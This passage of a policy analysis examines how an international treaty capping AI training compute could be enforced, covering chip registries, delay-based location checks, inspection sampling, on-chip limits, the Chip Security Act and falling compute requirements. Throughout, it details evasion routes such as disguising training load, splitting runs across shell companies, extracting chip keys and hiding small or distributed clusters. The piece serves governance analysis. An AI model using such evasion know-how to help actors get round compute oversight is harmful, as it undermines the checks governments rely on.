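Chip usage gives some clues about whether a customer is training a model. A training run usually keeps all its chips close to full load for days or weeks, sends heavy traffic between servers, and regularly saves very large files. Inference tends to rise and fall with the number of users and needs less traffic between servers. A customer that knew about checks for these patterns could disguise training by varying the load or mixing in other work, though this would waste some of the computing power it was paying for.

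An operator would have to inspect the customer's software, which most operators promise not to do and some can't do. A customer that rents whole servers controls everything that runs on them, and the H100 has a security mode that encrypts data on its way to and from the chip and blocks the operator from reading the chip's memory. The exception for recommender systems already has this problem, because an operator can hardly promise that rented chips run nothing else without checking what they run.

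The American rule mostly avoids the question by focusing on the customer's identity. Katten recommends that operators screen customers and their owners, get written statements about model training, forbid resale in the contract, and keep the right to audit and cut off a customer. These checks work reasonably well on known companies but are much weaker against a shell company in a member state with a local director and a plausible business plan. Smugglers use the same kind of company to buy servers.

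### Splitting a run among providers

A buyer can also keep each provider from seeing the whole job. The easiest way is to train in stages. The buyer rents 700 H100s from one company for three days, saves the partly trained model, and continues on another company's machines. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the saved files total about a terabyte, which a fast connection can transfer in 15 minutes. Five providers, each used for a little over three days, would be enough for 10^24 FLOP, and each would have a record of only a fifth of the run.

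Section 744.24 probably wouldn't cover a buyer who splits a training run among providers, because the providers don't share workloads as a unified whole and none supplies more than 12 million TPP. A reporting level of 10^22 FLOP would make splitting the run much harder, because the buyer would need about a hundred providers to stay unreported. Even then, the buyer would need only ten providers to post-train an existing model up to the MIRI draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP.

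Splitting a run into stages saves no time, so it wouldn't help much with a run of 10^26 FLOP, which takes more than four years on 750 H100s. To finish sooner, the buyer would have to use several providers at once. Ten providers with 750 chips each could in theory finish in five months, but the sites would have to exchange updates to the model over ordinary networks, which are far slower than the cables inside a data centre. Developers have trained smaller models this way, with some loss of efficiency.

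Members could deal with both methods by sending each provider's records to a common register that adds up chip-hours by customer. A buyer that used a different shell company with each provider would still look like several small customers, so the register would also need reliable information about who owns each company, which many countries don't collect.

### Supervised computing in place of chips

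The MIRI draft allows supervised renting by default. Such remote access can also help members by reducing non-member governments' need to import chips. A hospital in a non-member state, for example, could use a diagnostic model on chips in Japan.

The main advantage of renting chips to non-members, rather than selling them, is that members keep the hardware. If a customer breaks the rules, the operator can end its access the same day, whereas a chip it had bought would keep working for years. Supervised access also reduces demand for smuggled chips among customers with legitimate uses, which leaves fewer dealers and routes for a government with worse intentions to use. If members banned both sales and renting, those customers would be left with smugglers and suppliers outside the agreement. If China stayed out, for example, Huawei could rent chips to other non-members, and one per cent of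 its data centre in Inner Mongolia could perform 10^24 FLOP in about a month.

The disadvantage of renting is that a country with good rented access has less reason to join the agreement. In the earlier model, a state loses 3 by joining, and an outsider loses 9 under a full ban by members with 90% of the chip supply. If supervised renting replaces 70% of what the ban takes away, the outsider loses only 2.7, which is less than it would lose by joining, so it stays out.

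Members could offer a non-member supervised access to rented chips if it declared the chips it already had and promised to respect the cap. This would make more sense than charging non-members more or limiting how much they rent, because the agreement needs those declarations and promises. The offer resembles the clause in the Montreal Protocol for states that comply without signing, and it would suit a government that accepts the limit but does not want Washington and Beijing to change its obligations. A government that wants a model above the cap would gain nothing from the offer and would keep looking for its own chips.

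Parts of this have American precedents. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) set up a scheme for supplying chips to vetted data centres abroad, but the November 2026 rule abolished it. The arrangement with the Emirates also gives trusted companies easier access. In both cases the chips go to the host country, whose government could seize them. Even a thousand seized H100s would be enough to break a strict cap, so members enforcing one would do better to keep the chips at home.

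Renting chips abroad would leave non-members dependent on foreign governments for hospital, banking and public services. They have reason to worry. In July 2025 Microsoft cut off services to Nayara Energy, a partly Russian-owned oil refiner in India, because of European sanctions, and restored them about a week later after the company went to court. Non-members would also have to send sensitive data abroad, where inspectors might examine how they were using the chips.

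Members could make the offer more attractive by promising not to cut off permitted uses during unrelated disputes, and by letting an independent panel decide whether a customer had broken the rules. They could also allow each country a few chips for emergencies, though under a cap of 10^24 FLOP the safe number is only about 32 H100s. Larger countries would probably still want their own chips, but that wouldn't prove they had a secret training project, because a cautious government with no such plans would want them too.

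## Tracking chips after they are sold

A country that insists on owning its AI chips can do almost anything with them after delivery unless someone keeps checking where they are. Tracking matters to an export ban because most legally sold chips would go to member states, and a non-member's easiest source would be chips diverted from those states.

### A chip's recorded life

Suppose a Taiwanese manufacturer sells a server with eight H100s to a data centre in Japan under the MIRI draft. The chips' record begins in the factory, where each one needs an identity that is hard to copy. A smuggler can forge a printed serial number, but Nvidia also builds a secret digital key into each H100. A message signed with that key proves which chip it came from.

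Under Article V, members must notify the Coalition Technical Body at least 14 days before the server moves and wait for its approval. Inspectors may watch the transfer. The Japanese operator then installs the server in a declared facility, which inspectors should be able to reach within about 12 hours of landing at an international airport. Japan enters the chips in a register that lists their type, number, location, identity and network connections, and updates it at least every 90 days.

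A register updated every 90 days is too slow to enforce a strict cap by itself, because a thousand missing H100s could complete seven runs of 10^24 FLOP between two updates. Article VII therefore adds continuous monitoring at each site. Inspectors may use cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and rerun some of the operator's declared work to see whether the results match. If inspectors can't be confident that the chips are doing only permitted work, the operator must switch them off.

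A broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and nobody may sell its parts without permission. Otherwise an operator could report chips as scrap and sell them to a repair shop. Companies can keep ownership of their chips. Large data centres can stay where they are, while owners of smaller clusters may have to move them into a monitored building and use them remotely.

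These rules apply to any group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. As chips get faster, fewer of them fit under this threshold. Eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips, which fit in one server, already exceed it. Smaller groups may stay outside monitored sites if their owners neither link them together nor move them around to avoid inspection.

Scher and colleagues ask members only for "reasonable efforts" to watch sales of these loose chips, because they expect few to remain once members have registered the larger clusters. That may be too lax for their own cap, since two groups of 16 chips smuggled into the same non-member would be enough for a run of 10^24 FLOP within a year. Registering every loose chip would close this gap but would create much more paperwork for small companies and laboratories.

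### Chips sold before tracking began

Records that start at the factory don't cover chips already in use. Article V gives each member 120 days to find, list and consolidate all its clusters above the 16-chip limit. According to the draft's appendix, registration would take two years: authorities would register clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest over the two years. A member could keep to that timetable and still break the treaty for most of the two years, so a final text would need deadlines that vary with cluster size. Scher and colleagues consider such staged deadlines but warn that they give governments more time to hide chips.

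Authorities in a member state can require owners to report their chips, compare the reports with manufacturers' sales records, and interview the technicians who build data centres. They can also buy chips from reluctant owners, including broken chips that somebody might otherwise repair.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides enforcement into three tasks: keeping monitored sites from breaking the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring, and finding hidden ones. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail first as violations come to require fewer chips. Using Epoch AI's data, they count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million to an owner. Epoch AI had located the buildings for only 15% of the total, but it was looking just for large sites it could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten expect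 that investigators could trace many of the other 4.5 million, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for.

The outward signs of a cluster fade as it gets smaller:

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual on so small a building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing distinctive; it fits in a 12-metre container |

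In one test that Koopmanschap and Barten cite, software that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies can probably do better than public researchers, but the owners weren't trying to hide their data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a government that did try might conceal a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

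Satellites could therefore help to enforce a cap of 10^26 FLOP, since a cluster too small for them to detect would usually need years to reach it. They would help little with a cap of 10^24 FLOP, which 100 H100s could reach in 116 days. Domestic reporting and sales records can reveal much smaller clusters, but only in countries that cooperate. To find clusters in a non-member state, members would have to rely on old export records, satellites and informants.

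Existing chips wear out, but slowly. If a million were untraceable and half of the remaining chips failed every three years, 125,000 would still work after nine years. Members would gain a lot by collecting good sales records before an agreement begins, while distributors still have them and owners have less reason to lie.

### Measuring distance by delay

Location verification means checking that a chip is still in the country to which it was sold. The cheapest method uses a network of reference servers in known places, as El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) describes. A server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back, and the server measures the delay. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay sets a greatest possible distance:

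maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If a reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away by cable. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the chip should be across the border in Johor, Malaysia. Guangzhou, in southern China, is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds, and a 10-millisecond reply would show that the chip is not there.

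Radio links and some new kinds of fibre carry signals at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a cautious inspector would put the limit at 1,500 km, which still excludes Guangzhou.

A slow reply proves much less than a fast one. If the chip that is supposed to be in Johor took 40 milliseconds to answer, it might be in China, or the network might be busy. Another server nearby might get a faster reply and resolve the uncertainty. The method is also imprecise near borders, because each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the possible distance. It can't show which building a chip is in, who is using it or what it is computing. A chip in Johor would pass every location check even if a company from a non-member state were using it remotely for a banned run.

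A smuggler can't cheat by placing a computer near the server to pass messages to a distant chip, because the detour makes the reply slower. But someone who extracted the chip's secret key could copy the key to that nearby computer, which would then answer immediately. A smuggler could also disconnect the chip. A missing reply is a useful warning, but chips also stop replying when they fail, and some secure data centres block outside connections, so somebody has to investigate.

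Frequent checks could give members some time to act. If servers contacted each chip daily and inspectors followed up within a week, members would learn that a thousand H100s were missing before anyone could finish a 12-day run on them. The members would still have to find the chips and persuade the government holding them to give them up.

*The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) says engineers have demonstrated this method on H100s. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. The estimate excludes the cost of investigating chips that don't reply, which would probably be far higher.

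### How many chips to inspect

Inspectors don't need to check every chip at a site. If a fraction f of the registered chips is missing and inspectors check n chosen at random, the chance of finding at least one gap is about

1 − (1 − f)^n

| Share of chips missing | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

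Random checks expose large thefts easily but are poor at exposing small ones. The limits given earlier on what any one non-member could safely hold were about 3,200 H100s under a cap of 10^26 FLOP and 32 under a cap of 10^24. If 3,200 chips were missing from a site of 10,000, inspectors would have a 95% chance of noticing after checking eight. If 32 were missing, they would have to check about 900 for the same chance.

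The difference is greater if the thieves take a few chips from each of many sites. If they stole 32 chips this way, inspectors would have to check 1.8 million of the world's 20.2 million chips to have the same 95% chance of discovering that at least one is missing. If the thieves stole 3,200, inspectors would have to check only about 19,000.

These figures hold only if the register is complete, because sampling can't find a chip that nobody listed. The operator must also be unable to predict the inspection. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) makes this point about the audits in a current American bill, which need only be "periodic". An operator with a week's notice could borrow chips from another site to fill its racks. Inspectors could prevent this by visiting several sites at once, or by cutting a site's outside connection and having every chip sign a message, which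 would be much faster than opening servers.

Inspections need no new technology, and Ansari rates them as ready to use, but they take a lot of people. The US nuclear regulator stations two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Staffing each of them the same way would take 670 to 2,650 inspectors and, at $240,000 each, cost roughly $160 million to $640 million a year. This estimate is crude because many of those sites have few AI chips and the count of sites is probably too low. The expense would still be small compared with the price of the chips.

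### Limits built into the chip

A more ambitious idea is to make the chip itself limit how much computing it does. The simplest of three designs Ansari describes would adapt counters that already record an H100's operations. But Nvidia built them to find faults, and an owner who controlled the chip's built-in software might be able to alter the readings.

Another design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip. Each allows a set amount of work and then stops an essential part of the chip until the owner gets a new digital licence. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion. In the third design, a separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters and leaves the AI chip, and can permanently disable the chip if someone breaks the seal.

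Nobody has built a working version of the security blocks or the sealed processor for AI chips. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development, followed by another four years before enough data centres have the new chips. Scher and colleagues expect development to take two to five years if the chips must resist a government that fears being caught. They hope engineers could then retrofit older chips within one or two years, if the authorities already knew where those chips were.

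A counter also can't distinguish training from inference, a problem data-centre operators already face. On a thousand H100s, an allowance small enough to stop a run of 10^24 FLOP would shut down an ordinary chatbot service after 12 days. Article VII therefore also permits limits on the speed of connections between chips. These would hamper training more than inference, at least until developers get better at training over slow connections.

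### Which methods would work against a government

| Method | Readiness | Main cost | Against a determined government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry | Near-term, according to Ansari | Staff and company paperwork | Weak alone, because a government can file false entries |
| Location checks | Near-term if done in software | Under $1 million for servers, plus investigations | Weak if it can extract keys or keep chips offline |
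| Inspections | Ready now | Possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year | Strong at declared sites; useless where inspectors can't go |
| On-chip usage limits | Years of development | Redesigning and replacing chips | Unknown; no working version to test |

Each method covers a weakness in another. Inspectors can use a registry to know what to look for, and they can go first to chips that have stopped responding. Koopmanschap and Barten are more confident about monitoring new and declared chips than about finding hidden ones, since a few companies control production and an inspector can always have a known site switched off. But they considered only technical feasibility. A government might refuse inspectors for political reasons long before the technology failed.

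Ansari argues that security hardware needs to reveal tampering, not make it impossible, much as nuclear inspectors rely on seals that show when someone has opened a container. That standard makes sense for a member state, which could lose its chip supply if inspectors found a broken seal. It is much less useful against a non-member that has smuggled chips in and has no supply to lose. To stop that government from using them, the chips would have to resist tampering or disable themselves.

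### The Chip Security Act

In early December 2026 the United States was close to requiring some of these checks on exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The original version would have required security mechanisms on AI chips before export and made exporters report evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. A marked-up draft from the House Rules Committee later loosened the bill by extending the deadline for the reporting duty from 180 days to one year. It also required chips to be "secured by" security mechanisms rather than "outfitted with" them, which leaves room for safeguards outside the chip.

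*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), proposed by the Republican congressman Bill Huizenga, is the most detailed recent version. It would have the Commerce Department report to Congress on the possible methods within 210 days of the bill becoming law. Within a year, the department would require a way of reliably detecting whether an exported AI chip had gone illegally to a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the department named. It could accept on-site audits, regular statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, delay-based location checks, or another method that worked well enough.

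The department could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It could waive the requirements if foreign chips without such safeguards were putting American companies at a serious disadvantage. The amendment does not direct it to require remote off-switches or hardware changes, or to track chips inside the United States. The rules would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so they apparently would not cover chips already in foreign data centres until those chips moved or changed hands.

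The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* praises the bill for letting companies use whatever methods work. But a company's statement about its own chips is much weaker evidence than a surprise inspection. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, enough for about ten extra staff. This suggests that companies would do most of the checking.

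The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026. According to Eastland, by early December it was awaiting a vote, with few changes, as part of the same defence bill as the MATCH Act.

The bill's sponsors said from the start that the technology already existed. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which counts Nvidia among its members, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic sponsor, later told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's staff had privately said the requirements were feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) quotes him as saying that their reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster said Nvidia's staff never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm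 his account.

Nvidia's products partly support Foster. In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that helps customers monitor their chips and can indicate which country they are in. On 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the software, and would check sites after delivery. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the 20.2 million that Koopmanschap and Barten count.

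The two sides are partly answering different questions. A cooperative cloud company can clearly use the software to report where its chips are. It is much less certain that the software would expose a smuggler who tampers with it. The industry is also right that nobody has tested this on millions of chips. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found in September that delay-based checks were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026). Their low cost is a good reason to try them, even if they catch only the less capable smugglers.

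The act would provide experience useful to a training-run agreement, and some of the records its members need. But members would have to redirect it at non-members and extend it to chips in their own countries, as they would with the American rules on renting. China is unlikely to let foreigners track its chips if American ones are exempt.

### Buyers' fears of spying and shutdown

Foreign buyers worry that a chip that reports its location could also report other information or be shut down remotely. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the H20, and Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or off-switches. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that delay-based checks require neither a back door nor an off-switch. But it says Nvidia sees both issues as a trust problem that could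 lose it customers abroad.

A location check by itself reveals only that a chip is switched on and roughly where it could be, but people fear that the software might do more. A buyer in Jakarta has no easy way to confirm that a software update from California only answers location requests, or that the next one won't collect more data. Any remote control is also a target for hackers, who might use it to shut down a hospital's computers.

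Some American lawmakers want more than location checks. Infobae reports that Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require every advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. Article VII of the MIRI draft also allows equipment that would let its Executive Council disable chips remotely if members couldn't verify that the chips' owners were following the rules. Ansari thinks many states would reject giving one country that power, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how several countries could share it.

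Members could make location checks easier to accept by publishing the software, letting several countries run the reference servers, and recording only whether a chip was inside a member state. The treaty could also rule out remote shutdown and leave enforcement to inspectors. This would weaken enforcement only slightly at declared sites, where an inspector can have the power cut, but chips that reached a non-member would keep working.

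Buyers' bargaining power would depend on their alternatives. Under an allied agreement, a buyer who distrusted American tracking could try to get chips from Huawei, though Huawei couldn't supply everyone. Under a US–China agreement, chips from both countries would come with the same checks, and a buyer who refused the checks would have almost no other supplier.

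## How dangerous runs could need fewer chips over time

Even a complete register of chips would protect members less each year, because developers keep finding ways to train an equally capable model with less computation. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, a term that covers better training data as well as better training methods. A non-member can train a better model on the same smuggled chips after five years than it could when it first got them.

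### How the requirement falls

Suppose that a capability takes C(0) FLOP to reach today, and that the requirement falls by a factor g each year. After t years it takes

C(t) = C(0) / g^t

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of g = 3 each year, a capability that needs 10^24 FLOP today will need a third of that next year and a ninth the year after. After 4.2 years it will need 10^22 FLOP, which 16 H100s can perform in about a week. The same drop takes 2.6 years at g = 6 and 1.7 years at g = 16.

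A looser cap has the same problem. To stop a non-member from finishing a run of 10^26 FLOP within a year, members would have to hold its stock to about 3,200 H100s. If what worries them is the model that such a run produces today, the safe stock shrinks as methods improve:

| Years from now | g = 3 | g = 6 | g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,200 H100s | 3,200 H100s | 3,200 H100s |
| 1 | 1,070 | 530 | 200 |
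| 2 | 360 | 89 | 13 |
| 4 | 40 | 2 or 3 | Less than one |

At g = 3, members that began with the loose cap would, after four years, need controls almost as tight as those for a cap of 10^24 FLOP. Hidden chips wear out too slowly to help much. If half of them fail every three years, the stock shrinks by about a fifth each year, but each surviving chip becomes three times as useful. The stock as a whole becomes about 2.4 times as useful each year, which removes much of the advantage that chips have over plutonium as a target for controls.

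Members could respond by lowering the cap. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body can change a threshold immediately if waiting would be dangerous, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Enforcing a lower cap is harder than adopting it, because each reduction means a smaller group of chips is enough to exceed it.

### How fast methods improve

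The most cited estimate of g comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who fitted a curve relating a language model's size, training data and year to how well it predicts text. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) summarises the result as the pre-training computation needed for a given performance falling by a factor of about three each year between 2012 and 2023. Scher and colleagues use this figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 for g, also based on 2024 research.

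Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to measure capability more broadly. They combined scores from 179 models on 38 tests into one scale. They then looked at families of Meta's Llama models, whose members differ in size but share a training recipe, to see how much capability extra computation buys by itself. On their scale, multiplying computation by e (about 2.7) adds 0.168 points. Frontier models were gaining 0.297 points a year beyond what their extra computation explained, so the yearly saving is

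g = e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The result depends heavily on which model family sets the exchange rate. Llama 2 gives a factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20. The full range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues can't explain why Llama 3.1 is so different.

MIRI used a simpler method on models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, it found the models that had reached that level with less computation than any before them, and drew a line through them. The computation needed falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average weighted toward the levels MIRI trusts most. These figures measure "catch-up" progress, the decline in the computation needed to match what somebody has already done. Members would worry about a non-member making this kind of progress. The estimate includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out, but each line is based on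 few models, and developers may have tuned recent models to do well on tests.

| Source | Evidence | Yearly factor g | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) | Small experiments, extrapolated to 10^23 FLOP | 2.2 | 5.7 years |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Text prediction, 2012 to 2023 | 3 | 4.2 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Combined test scores | 6 (range 1 to 50) | 2.6 years |
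| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | Judgement after reviewing the estimates | 10 (80% range 2 to 50) | 2 years |
| MIRI | Most economical models, 2023 to 2025 | 16 or 60 | 1.7 or 1.1 years |

Epoch AI found error bars from 1.1 to 300 across published estimates of how fast the requirement falls, and describes the evidence as "pretty shoddy". Researchers often have to guess how much computation a company used. The 2024 method also wrongly assumes that all companies have equally good techniques at any given time. Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this could reduce the estimated growth rate to as little as a ninth. Still, several methods with different flaws all give estimates that the requirement falls by a factor of several each year, and Epoch AI doubts that this is a coincidence.

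*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which gives the lowest estimate in the table, also explains the savings differently. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. According to Epoch AI, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Much of the progress that seems to come from many new ideas may therefore come from one old idea, the transformer, which saves more compute as runs grow.

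That would help a training-run agreement, because a cap stops runs from growing. In experiments at around 10^16 FLOP, a decade of progress may have cut the computation needed by only a factor of 20, or about 1.35 a year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take 15 years. But the largest run in the experiments used about 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the size to which the table's estimate applies. Epoch AI also notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation. It thinks the more likely reason is better data, which developers could keep improving under a cap on operations.

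Members would be unwise to build an agreement around any single value of g. A factor of 3 is a reasonable minimum to plan for if research continues, and a factor of 10 is plausible enough that they should decide in advance how to respond to it.

### Training across scattered sites

A non-member could also get more from its chips by linking sites that are each too small to attract attention. In the simplest arrangement, every site holds a full copy of the model and works on its own share of the training data. At each step, every site calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections to all the parameters. The sites then average their gradients so the copies stay identical.

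Exchanging gradients over the network is the bottleneck. For a model with 70 billion parameters, a gradient stored at two bytes per number takes up 140 gigabytes, and sending it over a connection of one gigabit per second takes about 19 minutes. A large run can have hundreds of thousands of steps, so exchanging the full gradient after each one would take years.

Researchers reduce the traffic between sites by letting each site train alone for many steps and then share only the total change to its copy of the model. Exchanging once every hundred steps instead of every step cuts the traffic a hundredfold. Sites can also send less precise numbers, send only the largest changes, or keep training while the updates travel. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the model may learn less from the same training data.

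Public runs of this kind have grown quickly. In late 2024 the American company Prime Intellect led the training of INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. The run used sites on three continents, and Prime Intellect reported that the chips were in use about 83% of the time. In 2026 a volunteer network trained Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens. That took nearly 5 × 10^23 FLOP, about half of the MIRI draft's cap. The network reported that its chips were busy more than 90% of the time. These percentages account only for time lost to waiting, not for any learning lost because copies of the model drifted apart.

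MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) considers a network that is deliberately hidden, unlike those above. The draft already barred owners from linking small unmonitored groups of chips, but if inspectors found one such site, its owner could deny that it was part of a larger network. After simulating such networks, MIRI added a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount in 16 H100s. The limit constrains evaders because each site needs enough memory for the model it is training. MIRI estimates that it nearly doubles the cost of a secret frontier-scale run and forces an evader to use five times as many sites.

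MIRI concludes that such a network would very probably be discovered. It would need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one, and any technician could report the network in return for protection. Inspectors who found one site might trace its connections to the others. Barnett is less confident that monitoring the connections would work, because a competent operator could disguise the traffic internet providers would look for.

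MIRI's argument is convincing for frontier-scale runs but much weaker at its own cap of 10^24 FLOP. On the usual assumptions, a run of that size needs about 390 H100s for a month, or 24 groups of 16, and a few trusted people could look after 24 sites. The argument also relies on inspectors and protected whistleblowers, which a non-member state would not have. A government that is shielding the project can put all 390 chips in one ordinary building. Scattered training is more useful to it for pooling chips that smugglers delivered to many buyers, or for attempting a much larger run without building a site that satellites could recognise.

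### Starting from someone else's model

A non-member can also build on a model whose weights (trained parameters) are public, so that it needs compute only for further training. The draft sets a lower limit on post-training, 10^23 FLOP, to address this case. According to Scher and colleagues, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is free to download, took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

The limit would allow developers to add about 2% to the computation already spent on gpt-oss-120B. It would probably have blocked at least one important model, DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model made by further training DeepSeek-V3. The draft estimates roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 and 3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3. The difference is sensitive to rounding, but it suggests that the further training used several times the computation the draft would allow.

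Members can't be sure that 10^23 FLOP will remain a safe limit. Epoch AI says companies publish too little about post-training for anyone to estimate how fast it is becoming more efficient. Scher and colleagues themselves worry about a discovery that makes much better use of fine-tuning, since a government that holds a strong open model could apply the discovery immediately.

Export controls do nothing about weights that are already public. The largest open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Barnett points out that even a developer who wanted to delete an unreleased model could not prove that it had, because ordinary training leaves copies on many chips and saves more during the run. Running a model also takes far fewer chips than training it. Barnett estimates that a cluster of only a few chips can run a frontier model. If members released a dangerous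 model, a chip ban could contain it only by keeping almost every AI chip out of non-member states.

A non-member that lacks a stronger model's weights can also train on its answers, a technique called distillation. An early example is DistilBERT, a smaller version of Google's language model BERT. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the original's capabilities with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training computation. If the same saving applied to a capability that takes 10^24 FLOP to train, the copy would take 3 × 10^22 FLOP, or about three weeks on 16 H100s. The saving may well not carry over, because BERT was a small model with a narrow range of uses.

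Distillation makes it riskier to reward cooperative non-members with access to members' models, because non-members could use any of the answers to train their own models. Scher and colleagues mention barring non-members from members' models as a further restriction. This ban would be hard to enforce against customers who used intermediaries, and it would remove one of the benefits members could most easily share.

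A distilled model is normally weaker than the model it learned from, so distillation mostly helps a non-member catch up. If members stopped training stronger models, and none of the existing ones were dangerous, copying them would do limited harm. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to greatly speed up work towards superintelligence. But any agreement would start from whatever models existed when it took effect, so that judgement becomes less reliable with each stronger model released before then.

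### A ban on some research

Scher and colleagues would try to slow algorithmic progress at its source. Article VIII of their draft restricts four kinds of research:

- training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train
- ways to train outside monitored sites or evade the computation limits
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

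Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would stay legal if it didn't advance general abilities. An office in the technical body would sort restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host prohibited research, so the article is partly a control on the spread of ideas. The web version, *Restricted Research* from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, is broader and covers any improvement in the efficiency of developing or using frontier models, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning.

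Part of the case for a ban is that it could slow the fall in the computation needed. If it reduced g from 3 to 1.5, a hundredfold fall would take more than 11 years instead of about four. Scher and colleagues are also concerned about sudden jumps, which, unlike a steady decline, might not give members time to lower the cap. They cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, nearly two years of progress at the average rate.

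To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies have only about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Inspectors would also examine the code of every permitted run above 10^22 FLOP. An unfamiliar technique in that code would be evidence that someone had done forbidden research.

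Scher and colleagues accept that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to track researchers, but argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power far more dangerously. That argument will persuade only people who think superintelligence is close. For anyone else, the ban means that governments supervise a large scientific field and that ordinary AI services miss out on savings in money and electricity.

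American law is another obstacle. Since 1946 the United States has treated certain nuclear information as secret from the moment anyone thinks of it, but the courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine from describing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule. Scher and colleagues also cite American export controls on encryption, which lasted until 1996. That precedent is less encouraging than they suggest, because an American programmer released the encryption program PGP in 1991 and it soon spread abroad despite the controls.

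The ban's largest gap, which export controls are supposed to fill, is that it binds only members, while a method published in a non-member state would be available everywhere. Barnett warns that researchers could move to countries that refuse monitoring, and that governments may not let inspectors into classified programmes. He also expects a ban aimed at people to lose much of its effect once AI systems can do the research themselves. He considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse, since nobody can take back a published idea. By contrast, a member that breaks the chip rules can surrender its chips.

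China's position would matter as much here as it does in chipmaking. Under a US–China agreement, the ban would cover most of the people who advance the field, so g could fall substantially even with some leakage. Under an agreement among allies that excluded China, Chinese laboratories would continue their research, and allied governments would be restricting their own scientists for a much smaller reduction in g.

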